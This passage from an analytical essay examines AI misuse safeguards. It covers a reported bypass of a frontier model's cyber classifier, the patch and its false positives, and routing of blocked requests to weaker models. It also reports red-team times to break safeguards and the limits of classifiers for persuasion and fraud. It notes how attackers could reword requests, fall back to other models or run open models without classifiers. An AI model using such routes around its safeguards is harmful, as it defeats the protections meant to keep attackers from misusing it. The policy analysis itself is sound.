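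This is a strong reply to the charge that Amazon's researchers had obtained something dangerous, but it doesn't show what else the technique might have obtained. If the test problems were easy enough for Haiku, they could not reveal any difference between Fable and weaker models. On a harder problem, the same technique might have produced help that only a Mythos-class model could give. To rule this out, Anthropic would have had to try the technique on tasks that Mythos can do and Opus can't. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but it reports no such test.

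Anthropic also claimed both that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model and that this bypass of its safeguards was harmless. These claims are in tension, but they can both be true if the bypass reached only easy tasks. An official without time to check might still reasonably have worried about the first claim, and an administration official told Axios that other models were not a threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

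### The fix and its price

Anthropic trained a new classifier while working with the government and Amazon. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1. Some US organisations had regained access to Mythos a few days earlier.

According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and in the rest the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. Moussouris was therefore wrong if she meant that Anthropic could not block the behaviour. But her main objection was about the burden on defenders, and Anthropic confirmed that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company did not say how much more often, so nobody outside it can judge whether the added protection justifies the extra false alarms.

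The 99% figure also doesn't measure how the classifier handles a reworded request with the same purpose, which is what an attacker would try next. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Their opinion carries some weight because their department had imposed the controls, but Anthropic published no results from their tests.

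The patch probably made little difference to the specific risk that Amazon had reported. When the new classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities, so an attacker working on those problems loses almost nothing. The block matters only for harder tasks at which Fable is better than Opus, and Amazon's report contained no evidence about those.

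In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris wrote that the patch had done the harm she predicted. Most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, so whenever their defensive work triggers a block, it goes to an older model, while attackers can keep using foreign and open-weight models. She also thinks other American developers are now under pressure to make their safeguards oversensitive to avoid similar controls. Her argument is strongest for the routine work in the Amazon report, where attackers clearly had alternatives, and weaker for the most advanced capabilities if no freely available model yet matches them. She expects many models to catch up within months, but even a few months could give defenders with access to Mythos time to repair important software.

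She relies more on precedents than on measurements. In the 1990s, US export controls on strong encryption led companies to ship weak encryption in browsers, which attackers exploited. A 2013 international agreement controlled "intrusion software" so broadly that it also covered reporting flaws and responding to attacks. These are good examples of rules that hurt defenders, but they don't show how many attacks a classifier prevents for each defender it slows down, and nobody seems to have measured that.

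In September, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyber tasks. It also reported fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch. Anthropic counts a false positive only when the classifier blocks something it was not intended to block, so a harmless request blocked inside the margin doesn't count. False positives can therefore fall even if users see as many harmless requests blocked as before, or more. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which doesn't rule out less severe ones.

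### Looking at the user as well as the text

If a defender and an attacker send the same words, a developer needs other information to tell them apart. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to be stricter with users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

In the earlier example, 10 of the 1,000 people sending an identical request are attackers. Suppose that account records lead the developer to flag eight of the attackers and 20 of the 990 defenders. Refusing only the flagged users would block 80% of the attackers and about 2% of the defenders. A classifier that reads only the request could not tell the two groups apart. But the flags come from past behaviour, so an attacker with a new or stolen account may look like any other user. Vetted access identifies the defenders instead.

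AISI's experts took about six hours to break the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5. That is much longer than the ten minutes Davies gave for harmful categories outside biology, although he did not say whether those included cyber. The comparison is between different models, but it suggests that a developer can extend this kind of protection to a new domain by working on that domain specifically.

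Outside chemistry and biology, the protection is not necessarily as worthwhile. After six hours of expert work, an attacker gets answers that may be useful immediately, and the safeguards that impose this delay also interrupt ordinary programming more often. The test also provides little evidence about account-level measures, because AISI's testers don't have to fear a ban as a criminal would.

### Harms without a clear boundary

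Anthropic's method needs written rules that classify the same text the same way every time. Even for chemical weapons, some supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden categories to label reliably. In some other domains, nearly every example would be that close.

Cybersecurity is manageable partly because a developer can block an activity regardless of its purpose. "Do not help find vulnerabilities" is a fairly clear rule, and although it blocks many honest people, a fallback model can still answer them. The equivalent rule for political persuasion would block all persuasive writing, including campaign speeches, charity appeals and a good deal of advertising, and few customers would accept that.

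A narrower rule would have to depend on facts outside the text, such as who is paying for a message, whether the reader knows that a machine wrote it, and how many other people are receiving it. A developer could instead try to block false claims. This might catch some of the most persuasive material, because the AI Security Institute found that the techniques that make models more persuasive also tend to make them less accurate. But the classifier would need to check facts, including disputed ones, and would still miss manipulative messages made of true statements.

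In large studies, AISI measured how persuasive different models are by comparing people's views on political issues before and after conversations with them. Larger models changed people's views more, but training a model specifically to persuade had a greater effect than making it larger. A separate survey of nearly 2,500 British voters and two randomised trials found no sign so far that AI use had increased belief in misinformation. None of these studies tested whether a classifier could distinguish harmful persuasion from ordinary persuasion.

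Classifiers have a similar problem with fraud. A bank's reminder about a missed payment and a criminal's imitation of it can be identical apart from the account number. A classifier could catch users who reveal their intent, for instance by explaining that the message is meant to deceive, but those users could stop explaining. The closest thing to a measured attack time is again AISI's ten minutes for categories outside biology, and Davies does not say whether fraud was among them.

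A developer can sometimes distinguish misuse from ordinary use across many exchanges, even when it can't from any single one. The Decoder reported that Fable 5's launch classifiers also covered distillation. One question from someone copying the model may look like any other customer's, but thousands of systematic questions from linked accounts do not. Mass fraud and political manipulation might leave similar patterns if the people responsible used only one company's model.

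Someone who wants to use AI for persuasion would not have to jailbreak a closed model. AISI found that smaller open-source models trained for persuasion could rival larger, more expensive ones, and anyone who runs such a model can leave out the classifiers.
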